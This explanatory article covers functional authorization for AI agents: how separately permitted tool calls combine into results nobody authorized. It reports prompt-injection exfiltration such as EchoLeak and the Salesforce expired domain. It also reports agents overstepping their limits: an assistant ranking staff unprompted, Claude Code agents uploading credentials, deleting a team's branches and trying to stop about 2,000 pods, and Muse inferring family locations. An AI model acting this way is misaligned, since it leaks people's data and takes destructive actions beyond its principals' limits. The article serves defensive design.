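# Functional authorization for AI agents: rules for what an agent may do with access it already has

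## What is functional authorization?

Functional authorization is the practice of stating what an AI agent may do with access it already has. For example, a company may let an agent read personnel records and send mail, but not want it to mail out what it works out from those records. A list of permissions such as "read records" and "send mail" doesn't express that limit. A functional authorization states which results the agent may bring about, for what purpose, and what it may derive or assemble from many separately permitted steps. The name is a description, not an established term, and engineers, standards bodies and lawyers write about much the same idea under other names.

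### Agents, tool calls and permission checks

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over many steps, for someone else. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define agents by their capacity for making decisions and "taking action with limited human supervision". The person or organisation for whom the agent acts, and from whom its authority comes, is the principal. (Security papers often use that word more widely, for agents and services too.)

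A language model cannot open a file or send a letter by itself. It produces a tool call, which is a structured request that names an operation, such as "send email", and fills in details such as the recipient and the text. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model reads the text in front of it and proposes an action, software outside the model carries the action out, and the result joins the text for the next round. The order of steps isn't fixed beforehand, as it is in a payroll program that runs the same routine every month and that an auditor can read in advance. The agent picks each step based on what the last one returned, which may include text written by strangers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats any request from the model that makes an outside system retrieve,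 change or transmit something as a matter for authorization, so authorization applies to reading data as much as to changing it.

To use the service that holds a company's calendars, an agent's software must present a credential, a piece of data such as a secret key or a signed token that its holder shows to gain entry. Authentication establishes who is making a request; NIST's glossary defines it as "verifying the identity of a user, process, or device". Authorization determines whether the requester may take a particular action. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the two because they fail differently: a valid token can prove that a request comes from a known agent without showing whether the agent's principal wanted it.

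An agent's credentials and software settings determine its technical access, meaning everything it can reach or invoke. A permission check is software that compares a request with a list of permissions and allows or refuses it. Most are per-call checks, which judge each tool call separately. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe per-call checks as the dominant safeguard for agents and say that operators treat a sequence as approved if each step was approved.

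### The travel report

Suppose the head of finance asks an AI agent that works as an office assistant for a quarterly report on travel costs. The company lets the agent read expense claims, staff calendars and the staff directory, write documents, and send mail. Each permission has an ordinary reason. The claims list the amounts, the calendars show which trip a claim belongs to, and the directory shows which department should bear the cost.

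An agent with the same five permissions can rank the staff by their likelihood of resigning and mail the list to their managers.

| Tool call | Use in the travel report | Use in the resignation list | Per-call check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read expense claims | Add up fares and hotels | Find people who have stopped visiting clients | Passes |
| Read calendars | Match claims to trips | Count private appointments in working hours and declined meetings for next quarter | Passes |
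| Read directory | Group costs by department | Look up start dates, grades and managers | Passes |
| Write document | Write the report | Write the ranking | Passes |
| Send mail | Send the report to the head of finance | Send the list to the managers | Passes |

The check compares each call with the permission for that kind of call. The agent may read calendars and send mail to a colleague, so those calls pass. No permission covers ranking people by how likely they are to leave, and the check never looks for one, because the model does the ranking in its own working text between calls, not through a tool. The list therefore reaches the managers, although the head of finance never asked for it and nobody in the company decided it should exist. The list may also be wrong. Someone with a run of private appointments may be ill, in which case the assistant has hinted at a medical matter to that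 person's manager.

All of this can happen without an attacker. The assistant might notice a drop in someone's travel while adding up the claims and produce the list as a helpful extra. An attacker could cause the same result through prompt injection, which means planting text that the model will read and mistake for an instruction, for instance in the comment field of an expense claim. The per-call check allows the calls in both cases.

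Researchers have described similar cases. In the opening example of *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent preparing an executive summary reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarizes the two together and emails the summary to a distribution list. Each call is permitted, but salary data meant for internal use ends up, in altered form, in an outgoing message where it should not be. The resignation list is a slightly different problem, since its readers work inside the company and some of them could perhaps open every one of those calendars themselves. The new element is the agent's inference from the calendars. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that combines calendar, location, email and contacts and infers relationships that no single source disclosed. Booth and colleagues leave open how sensitive data becomes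 once an agent has aggregated it, and whether the user who asked for the result may see it.

Pandey and colleagues describe a subtler case. A scheduling assistant may tell outsiders when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. It reads the calendar and proposes some of the free slots. If it chooses different free slots when a busy slot is a confidential interview, its proposal leaks information about the interview, even though no message mentions it. Someone can detect the leak only by comparing two runs that have the same free slots but different hidden reasons for the busy ones.

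### Functional grants, derived actions and combination rules

A functional grant states what an agent may do with its technical access, for what purpose and within what limits. For the office assistant it might read: "Use expense claims, calendars and the directory to total last quarter's travel costs by department, and send the totals to the head of finance. Do not assess any individual." The grant leaves the assistant's five permissions unchanged and sets out how it may use them.

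A derived action is an action or result that an agent reaches by combining, repeating or building on steps that are each permitted. The resignation list is a derived action, but so is the travel report, which comes from the same kinds of call. People want agents to perform derived actions. Surapani and colleagues point to a resulting tension between usefulness and privacy, because an agent that is better at synthesis produces more facts that were in none of its sources. Banning all derived actions would make the assistant useless, so a functional grant has to separate the wanted ones from the rest.

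One way to do that is a combination rule, which forbids or limits several actions taken together though each is allowed alone. The company could rule that an assistant which has read individual calendars may not send anyone a document assessing named employees. To apply such a rule, software must keep a session history, a record of what the agent and any agents it uses have already done on the task. Muruaga builds a system on this principle. Each agent's authority has four parts: permitted resources, permitted types of action, permitted classes of data, and prohibited combinations of action types. An enforcement point outside the model compares each new request with the session history and refuses any that would complete a prohibited combination. The effect of such a rule depends on how finely the company defines its action types. In the travel example, a ban on combining "read calendar"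 with "send mail" would block both the resignation list and the travel report.

In Muruaga's terms, the list is both an "intent violation", because it has nothing to do with the task the principal delegated, and an "unsafe composition", because it combines permitted actions into a result the company would prohibit. One fault can occur without the other. If a manager had asked for the list, the assistant would have kept to its task but still combined private calendars with expense claims in a way the company never approved. A grant that only limits the agent to its task would not prevent this.

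### Capability and authority

These definitions rest on an older distinction between being able to do something and having the right to do it. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, which Bucci and Lu wrote for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body that develops standards for digital identity, describes functionality as what a system is able to do and authority as "the legitimate right to act". The two vary independently, so a system can do a task accurately while exceeding its authority, as the assistant would if its ranking turned out to be right. A system can also do harm while staying within its authority, if whoever set the limits set them badly.

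Bucci and Lu trace the problem to how technical systems represent authority. A credential records that a system may perform a class of actions, but usually not the conditions and purposes the principal had in mind. This matters less between people, because rules, professional norms and personal accountability fill the gap. A bookkeeper who can open every calendar in the firm knows that this access isn't permission to study them. Bucci and Lu argue that someone has to build the distinction between access and permission into software, and that systems otherwise act up to the limit of what they can do. That last claim is too strong for current models, which often hold back unprompted. Pandey and colleagues found in an offline audit that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, resisted every class of violation they tried. But they attribute this to the model's behaviour rather than to any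 check, so a principal who relies on the result is trusting the model to behave well.

The foundation's text is an early draft, version 0.1, and argues from principle without experiments. In it, Bucci and Lu hold that a system exercises no authority when it only analyses or recommends, and that authority comes into play when the system commits resources or changes something in its surroundings. On that view, the assistant in the travel example needs no authority to rank the staff, but does need it to save or mail the result. Surapani and colleagues would apply limits earlier, since they want to restrict cumulative use of information and derived outputs as well as single calls. Their broader view fits the example better, because even if the assistant only displays the resignation list to the head of finance, the head of finance learns what nobody meant to disclose.

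Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, divides the ground more finely, into four things that people tend to run together:

- **Capability** is everything the agent can technically produce with its model, tools, credentials and surroundings. For the office assistant this includes the resignation list.
- **The assigned role** is the function that the agent's instructions describe, for example "you prepare travel-cost reports". Such an instruction steers the model but does not bind it. Shajari's own example is a model told to act as a research analyst, which can still put together a valid order to a stockbroker if it has the tool.
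- **The declared ceiling** is the most that the principal allows, here departmental totals for the head of finance.
- **Effective authority** is the part of the ceiling that current evidence and policy justify at a given moment.

Every request that effective authority allows must also fall under the ceiling, so effective authority can shrink and recover but cannot grow past what the principal declared. It can shrink even when the agent stays the same. Shajari describes a trading agent that passed its tests under stated assumptions about market volatility. When a severe disruption breaks those assumptions, the test results remain genuine but no longer apply, and policy may restrict the agent to smaller positions, to trades that a person approves, or to recommendations. In the office example, the company might replace the assistant's model with one that nobody has tested on personnel data.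 The assistant might then have to leave its reports as drafts until someone reruns the tests, even though the head of finance has not changed the ceiling.

An agent with standing authority may still need clearance for a particular request. The trading agent may have a limit of $10,000 per order and still have to hold an $8,000 order until it gets a clearance that policy requires for that order.

Shajari tested a prototype only in trading, against a simulated broker, and leaves to future work the case where several agents' individually authorized actions together cause harm. The scheme's ceiling can include a limit on function, but the scheme doesn't specify what that limit should be. If the head of finance writes the ceiling as a list of action types that includes "read calendars" and "send mail", it will still allow the resignation list.

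The US standards agency NIST supports separating an agent's role from its authority. On October 27, 2026, it published ten design tenets for agent identity systems. These separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST also says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and concedes that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet.

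### Other names for the idea

The vocabulary is unsettled, and the terms overlap without being synonyms. Several tie what an agent may do to the reason for its work. Intent-based authorization allows a tool call only if the user's present request justifies it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, contrast this with the permissions attached to a credential, which cover everything the agent may ever do. By "intent" they mean the user's stated request, not a state of mind, and in their system intent can narrow the standing permissions but never widen them. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) uses "purpose binding" for tying access to a declared purpose, and cites an industry study which found that 90% of government organizations have no such controls for AI agents. OpenFGA, an open-source authorization system, uses "task-based authorization" for agents that start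 with no permissions and receive narrow ones for each task, with an optional expiry date or limit on turns. This is closer to limiting what access an agent has than to governing how it uses that access. The travel report needs all five permissions, so an assistant that received them for this task alone could still use them to compile the resignation list.

Bucci and Lu's phrase "scope of authority" is the broadest of these terms. It covers any limit that a principal attaches to a delegation. A delegation passes some or all of the principal's authority to an agent, or from one agent to another.

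Other terms concern combinations. Muruaga uses "composition closure" for rules that prohibit certain combinations and that software checks against the session history. Most of the other terms name the failure rather than the remedy. Pandey and colleagues use "compositional authorization failure", Jiang and colleagues use "permission laundering", and Surapani and colleagues use "aggregation inference" for knowledge that emerges from several permitted sources.

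In October 2026, US security agencies used the phrase "intended task scope" in defining a control incident, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They define it as a significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the policies or controls its operator uses to set that scope or secure human oversight. These policies may be explicit or implicit. The agencies count an action that results from prompt injection as instructed. Under that definition, the resignation list could be a control incident if the assistant drew it up unprompted, but not if it followed an instruction planted in an expense claim.

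## How does it differ from limiting an agent's technical access?

A limit on technical access decides whether a request may reach a resource, based on facts available when the request arrives, such as who is asking, for which record, and at what time. A functional grant also covers what the agent does with the data afterwards. Access limits can be very fine-grained, and some newer ones let a principal specify nearly as much as a functional grant would. But they don't control how the agent uses data it has already obtained, as the example of the office assistant's travel report and resignation list shows.

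### Roles, attributes and relationships

Role-based access control attaches permissions to job functions, so whether a request is allowed depends on the requester's role, the operation and the resource. Surapani and colleagues find roles too coarse for judging single tool calls. In their example, a "support assistant" role bundles permissions that should vary with the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data.

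Attribute-based access control checks properties of the requester, the resource, the action and the context against a rule. It can allow an assistant to read only calendar entries marked as business travel, and only during working hours. Purpose can also be an attribute, but someone has to supply its value. If the agent's own software fills in "purpose: travel report", the decision depends on information from the model that the rule is supposed to govern. If there is no trustworthy source for the purpose, the rule blocks requests it should allow.

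Relationship-based access control derives permissions from links between people and things, such as "owner of" or "member of". Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, write the check as a question of membership:

Check(u, ℓ, o) holds exactly when u ∈ Users(o, ℓ)

Here u is the requester, o is the object, and ℓ is a relation such as "viewer". Users(o, ℓ) is the set of everyone with that relation to the object, directly or through groups and folders. Conditions on these relationships can make the result depend on circumstances such as the time of the request. The check has no term for what the requester will do with the object, and relationships alone cannot express whether a series of steps stays within an approved purpose.

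### Limits carried in tokens

OAuth 2.0 is the usual standard for letting an application use a person's account without giving it the password. An authorization server issues a token, and the service that holds the data checks it. The token carries scopes, short labels such as "files.read" or "email.send" that name the kinds of operation the user allowed. Surapani and colleagues point out that "files.read" doesn't specify which documents the task involves, who may receive them, how many reads it should take, or that the permission should end when the task does.

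*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell; internet standard RFC 9396) replaces the label with a structured entry. Its main example authorizes a payment of €123.50 to "Merchant A" and gives the merchant's account number. Common fields name the service, the actions, the types of data, a particular resource and the level of privilege, and each service can add its own.

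In this standard, rights can only be added together. An entry that lists "read" and "write" together with "contacts" and "photos" grants all four pairings. An application that wants only to read contacts and write photos sends two entries and receives the rights in both. The standard has no entry that means "either of these, but not both". A service could invent a field for that, but the mail service would then need a record of what the agent had done at the calendar service. The standard also has no general way to tell which of two requests is broader, because each service defines its own fields.

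In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), Jones, Nadalin and colleagues describe how a service in a chain can trade the token it received for another, often a narrower one that suits the next service. The new token can name both the user and the party now acting for the user, and it can include earlier actors as a nested history. But under the standard, services must base access decisions only on the token's main contents and the current actor, not on that history. Suppose one agent reads the calendars, a second writes a document from the first agent's notes, and a third mails the document. The mail service may consider the user and the third agent, but not the first two. Even the full history would list only which agents acted, not what they had read. In the April draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) adds that existing specifications still lack a consistent way to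 represent delegated actors across different kinds of token.

### Limits on the details of a call

An argument allow-list checks the details that the model fills in when it calls a tool. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) runs on a separate machine from the agent and checks each call against the user's role, then against rules on file paths, web addresses, recipients and the size of what the agent writes. It also limits how often the agent may use each tool. Such lists can block legitimate actions. In a test on banking tasks, the gateway blocked one legitimate payment, the first to that payee. Kodathala also acknowledges that a sequence of permitted calls can still add up to an unwanted outcome.

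The table applies each kind of limit to the office assistant about as strictly as the travel report allows.

| Kind of limit | A strict rule for the travel report | What the rule still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based | Reporting assistants may read claims, calendars and the directory, write documents and send mail | Any use of any calendar |
| Attribute-based | The assistant may read last quarter's entries during a task labelled "travel report" | Ranking staff during a task with that label |
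| Relationship-based | The assistant may read the calendars of staff whose costs the head of finance oversees | Comparing those calendars with each person's claims |
| OAuth scope | "calendar.read" and "email.send" | Mailing anything to anyone |
| Rich authorization request | The assistant may read trip entries from last quarter | Using those entries to see who has stopped travelling |
| Token exchange | A writing agent gets a token for the document service only | Writing the ranking from notes that another agent supplies |
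| Argument allow-list | Mail may go only to the head of finance | Mailing the ranking to the head of finance |

Surapani and colleagues conclude that agents need a mixture of these models, together with controls on where information flows.

### How a limit gets lost in translation

A limit that a principal states correctly may not reach the service that should apply it. Zhou and Zhang (2026) give an example in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research. A user permits an agent to send a summary, S, to Alice. The system records the content and recipient correctly in a structured policy, but then issues a credential that grants a general permission to send mail. The agent addresses a message to Bob, and the mail service finds the credential valid and delivers the message. Every component has followed its own rule. Better checking of the credential would not help,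 because it never contained the restrictions on content and recipient. Someone has to add those restrictions to the mail service's checks or enforce them before the request reaches the service.

Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a condition:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

- P is the policy that the user approved, here "send S to Alice".
- M(P) is the machinery that implements the policy, meaning the credentials and the enforcement rules. Here it is a token for sending mail.
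- E(M(P)) is the set of all effects which that machinery allows. With a general mail token, this includes any message to any address.
- α (alpha) translates those effects into the terms of the policy. It turns a technical request to the mail service into a description such as "send S to Bob".
- ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects, or sequences of effects, that the policy permits. Here it holds deliveries of S to Alice.
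- ⊆ means "is a subset of".

The condition requires every action the controls allow, once translated into the policy's terms, to be one the policy permits. The mail token fails because it allows "send S to Bob", which is outside ⟦P⟧. It fails even if the agent never writes to Bob, because the condition concerns what the controls allow, not what the agent did. An agent's clean record therefore doesn't show that the controls enforce a limit in the policy. A mail service that refused every message would satisfy the condition, as do other controls that are too strict, but they prevent useful work.

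A program can check the condition only if someone writes the policy and the descriptions of the tools' effects in a restricted logical language in which every question has a computable answer. The translation α must also err towards including too many effects, and the agent must have no way around the checks. For rules about order or running totals, both sides of the condition must cover whole histories of actions.

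Such a language can easily express "Recipient is Alice", but not "Do not assess any individual", a rule from the functional grant for the travel report, because α would have to detect an assessment in a page of prose. The condition also takes P as given, so even a perfect translation keeps the faults of a badly written policy.

### Earlier attempts to govern use

Computer scientists had tried to control what happens after access long before language-model agents existed. In 2004 Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, observed that classic access control checks a request once, before access begins, and then lets the access continue without further checks. Their model, usage control, adds three things:

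- **Obligations** are acts that someone must perform in return for access.
- **Conditions** concern the surroundings, such as the state of the system.
- **Continuing checks** can end access midway, and they draw on attributes that change with use, as when buying an e-book lowers the reader's balance.

Changing attributes let the system base decisions on an agent's earlier actions. A company could use them for a simple combination rule in which the first look at a calendar marks the assistant, and the mail service refuses anyone with that mark. This approach is limited by what the system can observe. To control data that have left the server, Park and Sandhu require trusted monitoring software on the recipient's own machine. No monitor on the calendar or mail service can follow what an agent works out between tool calls.

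Recent work is reviving usage control. *From Access Control to Usage Control with User-Managed Access* (2026) replaces the built-in access control of Solid, a web platform for data storage, with usage policies written in a standard rights language. *Anumati* (2026) applies usage policies to the terms that agents accept when they call outside services. A scope settles only whether something is permitted, while a usage policy means "permitted, under these conditions, as of this version, subject to change". Shajari's scheme of effective authority also extends usage control.

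Purpose-based access control addresses the reason for access more directly. In *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, Byun and Li label data with allowed and prohibited purposes, then compare these with the purpose of each request. Purposes form a tree, and prohibitions override permissions. If a customer allows every purpose except third-party marketing, a request for "administration" passes, but one for "marketing" fails because marketing includes third-party marketing.

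The method depends on knowing the purpose of a request, and Byun and Li consider three ways to find out. Users can state it, which "requires complete trust on the users". The system can register each application for one purpose, but this fails for complex applications that serve several. Or the system can infer the purpose from context, which is hard to do accurately. Byun and Li choose stated purposes and add a check that the user's role may claim that purpose. An office assistant would pass this check by stating "travel report", and nothing would then keep it to that purpose. Byun and Li explicitly exclude the question of where information flows after a request succeeds. Registering the application would work no better, since a general-purpose agent serves several purposes.

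An action's purpose is hard to determine because it depends on the plan behind the action. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) defines an action as being for a purpose if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose. For example, a physician might take an X-ray and send the patient's record to a private practice that the physician owns. If the diagnosis requires the practice's analysis, sending the record is for treatment. If the X-ray already shows the problem, sending the record is redundant and so not for treatment, because the physician could skip that step and still reach the diagnosis.

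An auditor sees the actions but not the plan, and because the same actions can serve different purposes, the auditor can never be sure which purpose lay behind them. But the auditor can sometimes prove a violation. Tschantz and colleagues model the physician's situation mathematically, score how well each step serves treatment, and compute the best plans. If none of those plans includes the action, it was not for treatment. By the same reasoning, an assistant that opens next quarter's calendars is not doing so to work on last quarter's travel costs. Reading last quarter's claims fits that purpose but doesn't prove it. The method assumes rational planning, so an agent that opened a useless file through inefficiency would look like a violator.

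### The case for narrow access

If use is hard to observe, it may be better to control access tightly than to regulate use. On this view, an agent that has only the access one task needs, and only while the task lasts, can do little harm, so separate rules about function are unnecessary. *Intent, Not Just Permissions*, from Auth0, a company that sells authorization software, describes a practical version. A user asks a scheduling agent to arrange a meeting with the design team. Before the agent starts, the application prompts the model to list the tools the request needs, and the list contains only the tool that creates calendar events. The application records a task that links the agent, the user and that tool, checks each call against the record, and deletes the record when the task ends. If an attacker slips in an instruction to export the customer contacts, the call fails even if the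 model tries to follow it.

This is an improvement because the check doesn't depend on the model's judgement and blocks the export even if nobody foresaw it. However, the check in Auth0's sample code includes the agent and the tool but not the task, so an agent with two open tasks could use each task's tools in the other. If deleting the permissions fails, they remain after the task ends. Auth0 also says that how to work out the right permissions from a request is unsolved. Broad permissions bring back the original problem, while narrow ones break legitimate work when the user adds a request halfway through.

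Ibrahim and Li argue for limiting the resources an agent can reach, because agents can trigger too many kinds of action for anyone to list every allowed operation. They would reuse the permissions an organisation already has. An employee's assistant would inherit the employee's access to documents, perhaps narrowed so that it may edit proposals but not budgets. Their framework adds delegation to the existing rules without rewriting them. An action needs both permission under those rules and a valid chain of delegation from a person, and each link must be narrower than the one before. A delegation can carry conditions, such as expiry after ten seconds. The system checks the chain at each request, so authority can change during a task, unlike the contents of an issued token, which stay fixed.

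The objection to enumeration is valid against long lists of permitted operations. It is weaker against functional grants, which can name a wanted result and a forbidden one without listing the operations that lead to either. Reusing an employee's permissions for an agent also has a hidden drawback, because the agent does not inherit the professional norms that limit how the employee uses them. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) raises another objection to the framework, which is that anyone who holds a permission can start a chain of delegation, so the data's owner has no separate say in whether an agent gets access.

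For the travel report, reducing the number of tools doesn't help, because both results need all five, but finer limits do. The report covers last quarter, so the calendar service can withhold next quarter's declined meetings. It can also return only entries marked as trips, which hides the private appointments. The directory can return departments without start dates, grades or managers, and the mail rule can allow messages only to the head of finance.

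After all this, the assistant can no longer compile the original resignation list. It can still notice whose claims declined over the quarter and tell the head of finance that those people may be about to leave. This list is weaker and probably less accurate, but the assistant is still assessing individuals.

The company could prevent even that by building a tool that returns only departmental totals, so that no individual claim reaches the model. For a quarterly report, this may well be the best answer. But a programmer has then built the limit on function into the tool, and the assistant can no longer find out why one department's fares doubled. Narrowing access prevents an unwanted result only if that result requires access that the permitted task doesn't need. When both need the same data, the principal has to give up part of the task or set rules for how the agent uses the data.

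### The access a task needs depends on the plan

The case for narrow access also assumes that a task needs a definite set of permissions. Zhou and Zhang dispute this with an example in which an assistant has to prepare a report from approved records. One plan processes the records locally. Another retrieves a broader set of data and sends it to a hosted analysis service, which discloses it to another company. Suppose both plans produce equally accurate and complete reports. The second plan may need every permission it uses, so a tool that trims unnecessary permissions would remove nothing, even though the task could be done without the disclosure.

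They therefore want the comparison to start with the choice of plan:

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

The agent should first look for a plan that achieves the user's goal at the required quality, using only the permissions available under the current grant. If several plans qualify, it should weigh how much access and disclosure each involves, along with its cost and the effort it requires from the user. If none qualifies, the agent can ask for a specific extension of the grant, offer a reduced result or seek clarification.

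Sometimes no plan is clearly the least intrusive. One plan may need sensitive local files while another sends less sensitive data to an outside company. Zhou and Zhang propose showing the user the alternatives in such cases. An agent may also have to look at some records before it can tell which plans would work. Zhou and Zhang suggest approving this access in stages, with limited access for exploring and a separate request for anything more.

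In Auth0's recipe, the application prompts the model to list the tools it needs, so the model's choice of plan determines how much access it gets. An assistant that plans to use the calendars to match claims to trips will list the calendars. If the claim forms already record the reason for each trip, another plan would not need the calendars, but nobody will learn this from a list of the tools that the first plan requires.

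Choosing the less intrusive plan reduces what an agent can misuse, but it does not determine what the agent may do with the access it still has, because A(π) counts permissions and not how the agent uses them. A plan for the travel report and a plan for the resignation list can require exactly the same permissions and differ only in the goal, g.

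## How do permitted steps add up to an action nobody authorized, and how often?

The resignation list comes from reading several kinds of record and drawing a conclusion from them. An agent can also overstep by repeating a permitted action, dividing it among other agents, or giving an ordinary answer where the wrong people can see it. The table lists seven such ways to overstep, with a small example of each. Real incidents often involve more than one.

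| Route | Example | Checks that pass | Limit that the result breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining a read to a send | A support agent quotes a customer's contract in a public forum | It may read contracts and post in the forum | Contract terms stay private |
| Inferring a new fact | A shopping agent works out from past orders where a customer's parents live | It may read the orders | The agent may use orders only to track parcels |
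| Accumulating small amounts | An agent makes thirty purchases of $40 | Each is under the $50 limit per purchase | The month's budget is $500 |
| Splitting a task among agents | Two purchasing agents buy one item each | Each may buy one item | The task calls for one item in all |
| Acquiring new access | An agent rents a server that comes with an administrator credential | The supplier, product and price are as approved | The task needs read-only access |
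| Replacing a failed step | An internal upload fails, so the agent publishes the file on a public site | It may read the file and use the site | The file stays inside the company |
| Showing a result to the wrong people | A finance chief's agent answers a salary question in a shared channel | The finance chief may read salaries, and the agent may post in the channel | The channel's other members may not see salaries |

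In every row, the agent already has the access it uses. This differs from the 2026 break-ins described by the newspaper Mint, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic, during security tests, entered outside systems they had no right to enter.

### Joining a read to a send

Zhou and Zhang point out that a right to read a document need not include a right to transmit it. However, an agent that has both permissions can disclose whatever it can read.

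Anthropic logs misbehaviour by agents inside the company, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes some of the entries. Claude Code is the company's coding agent. One agent uploaded an engineer's credential for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to an internal compute cluster. Another, trying to share a debugging script, prepared to post it through a GitHub sharing service, although the user might have considered the script confidential. Anthropic attributes cases like these to overeagerness, in which the model tries to help and takes a step the user didn't intend.

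Attackers can also combine permitted steps into an action nobody authorized. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers disclosed in June 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and the recipient didn't have to open it. Copilot would later retrieve the email along with the recipient's files and encode sensitive data from them in a web address that led to the attacker. The system checked that the recipient could read the files, but not where their contents went. Microsoft has since deployed a fix.

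A check on destinations can also fail. In a similar flaw in Salesforce's agent product, customer data could go to a web domain that was still on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations after its registration had expired. Anyone could buy the domain for $5 and receive the data.

Kolhe groups these two with flaws in products from Anthropic and ServiceNow, and sees the same pattern in all four, in which the system checks access when the agent retrieves data but not when the agent releases it. The ServiceNow flaw fits this pattern poorly, because it let an attacker who knew a person's email address impersonate that person. That is an authentication failure, and it would be dangerous without any combination of steps. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells authorization software, and so has a commercial interest in a diagnosis that calls for more of it.

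### Inferring a new fact

As with the resignation list, a permission check may have nothing to examine when an agent draws an inference. *Meta's Muse AI Assistant Uncovers a User's Family Location* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that in early testing, Meta's personal agent Muse worked out where a user's family lived from an Amazon shipping address. A shop needs that address to deliver a parcel, but combined with other details from the user's connected accounts, it can reveal where relatives live without their consent.

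This oversteps only if it goes past the limit the user had in mind. Someone who asks Muse to plan a family visit may be glad that it has the name of the town. Permission to read orders covers both that use and one the user would object to.

A permission that sounds harmless can cover sensitive records, so sometimes the agent doesn't need to infer much. *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, describes a Meta employee whom Muse reminded to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She didn't recall giving Muse access to other apps. A colleague found that on Android phones Muse had permission by default to read push notifications, which can show the text of incoming messages. Encryption protects a message in transit, but not once the phone displays it. Reuters repeated the test with staff from Signal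 and the AI Now Institute, a research group, and the results indicated that the problem continued. Meta called such cases "isolated incidents" and said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant.

The same investigation shows why to be cautious about reports that an agent knew something surprising. Another employee, who had never discussed banking with Muse, received two bank balances from it and feared they were someone else's. Meta said that many of the messages employees took as signs of mixed-up accounts were hallucinations. An invented balance reveals nothing about anyone's account, but the recipient can't easily tell that it's invented.

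An agent may also act on a guess about what the user meant. In Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had authorized canceling one particular job, but the one the agent picked could have belonged to a colleague.

### Small amounts and shared limits

A limit on each action doesn't limit the total. An agent with a $50 limit per purchase can make thirty $40 purchases and spend $1,200. Keeping a running total and checking each purchase against it prevents this only if someone has set a limit for the total and the software counts the right thing.

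Counting an agent's calls can understate how much it deletes. A user at Anthropic asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and it can exist both on the programmer's own computer and on a server the whole team uses. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern that matched a group of their names, and issued a single command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies. Permission to delete one branch doesn't imply permission to delete a whole group from the team's server, but a check that counted calls would have counted the group deletion as one call.

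Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger near miss. In auto mode, a second model judges the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (units of running software on a cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The second model flagged the commands before they ran.

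When several agents share a task, each can stay within its own limit while together they exceed the overall limit. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent authorized to buy one item delegates to two purchasing agents and permits each to buy one. Both do, and the principal ends up with two items. The mistake was to give each purchaser a copy of the limit when the two should have shared it.

One agent can cause the same result by retrying. It orders the item and the shop completes the purchase, but the connection times out before the confirmation arrives, so the agent orders again.

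Software engineers have standard remedies for both problems. Before buying, each agent reserves an item from a shared allowance. The system checks what remains and makes the reservation in one indivisible step, so two agents can't both take the last item. For retries, every attempt at the same purchase carries the same identifier, so the shop can recognize and ignore repeats.

The second remedy works less well for agents because it assumes that a program will repeat its request unchanged. After a timeout, an agent may reconsider its plan and order from a different shop, or split the order in two. The new requests don't carry the original identifier, so the shop treats them as new. Zhou and Zhang would therefore keep an item reserved until someone finds out whether the first purchase went through. Withdrawing the agent's authority blocks another attempt, but the shop may already have completed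 the order.

Splitting a task can also hide who asked for what. In Claude Code, an agent can hand part of its work to a subagent. The first agent's instructions appear to the subagent where a user's message normally would, so a check limited to the subagent's session would treat them as the user's wishes. Anthropic therefore also checks the work when the agent delegates it, while the instructions can still be compared with what the user said.

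### Acquired accounts and credentials

Some permitted steps give the agent new access. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical task that allows an agent to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only server. The agent places an order that matches the approval, the price is within the limit, the payment is valid, and the receipt confirms delivery. But the server comes with an administrator credential that can affect outside systems.

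Stricter checks on the transaction wouldn't help, since nothing is wrong with it. Zhu and Wang prove a general version of this point. Two purchases can have identical records but deliver different powers, one safe and one unsafe. A monitor with access only to the records must treat both purchases the same way, so it either allows the unsafe server or blocks the safe one.

Two variations show why a spending limit is a poor substitute for a limit on access:

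- **Free resources.** A task permits one active worker program. The agent signs up for four free ones under four different names. It has spent nothing, so the budget check never objects.
- **Refunds.** The agent returns a purchase and gets its money back, but the credential that came with the purchase still works. The agent can spend the same money again and hold both credentials.

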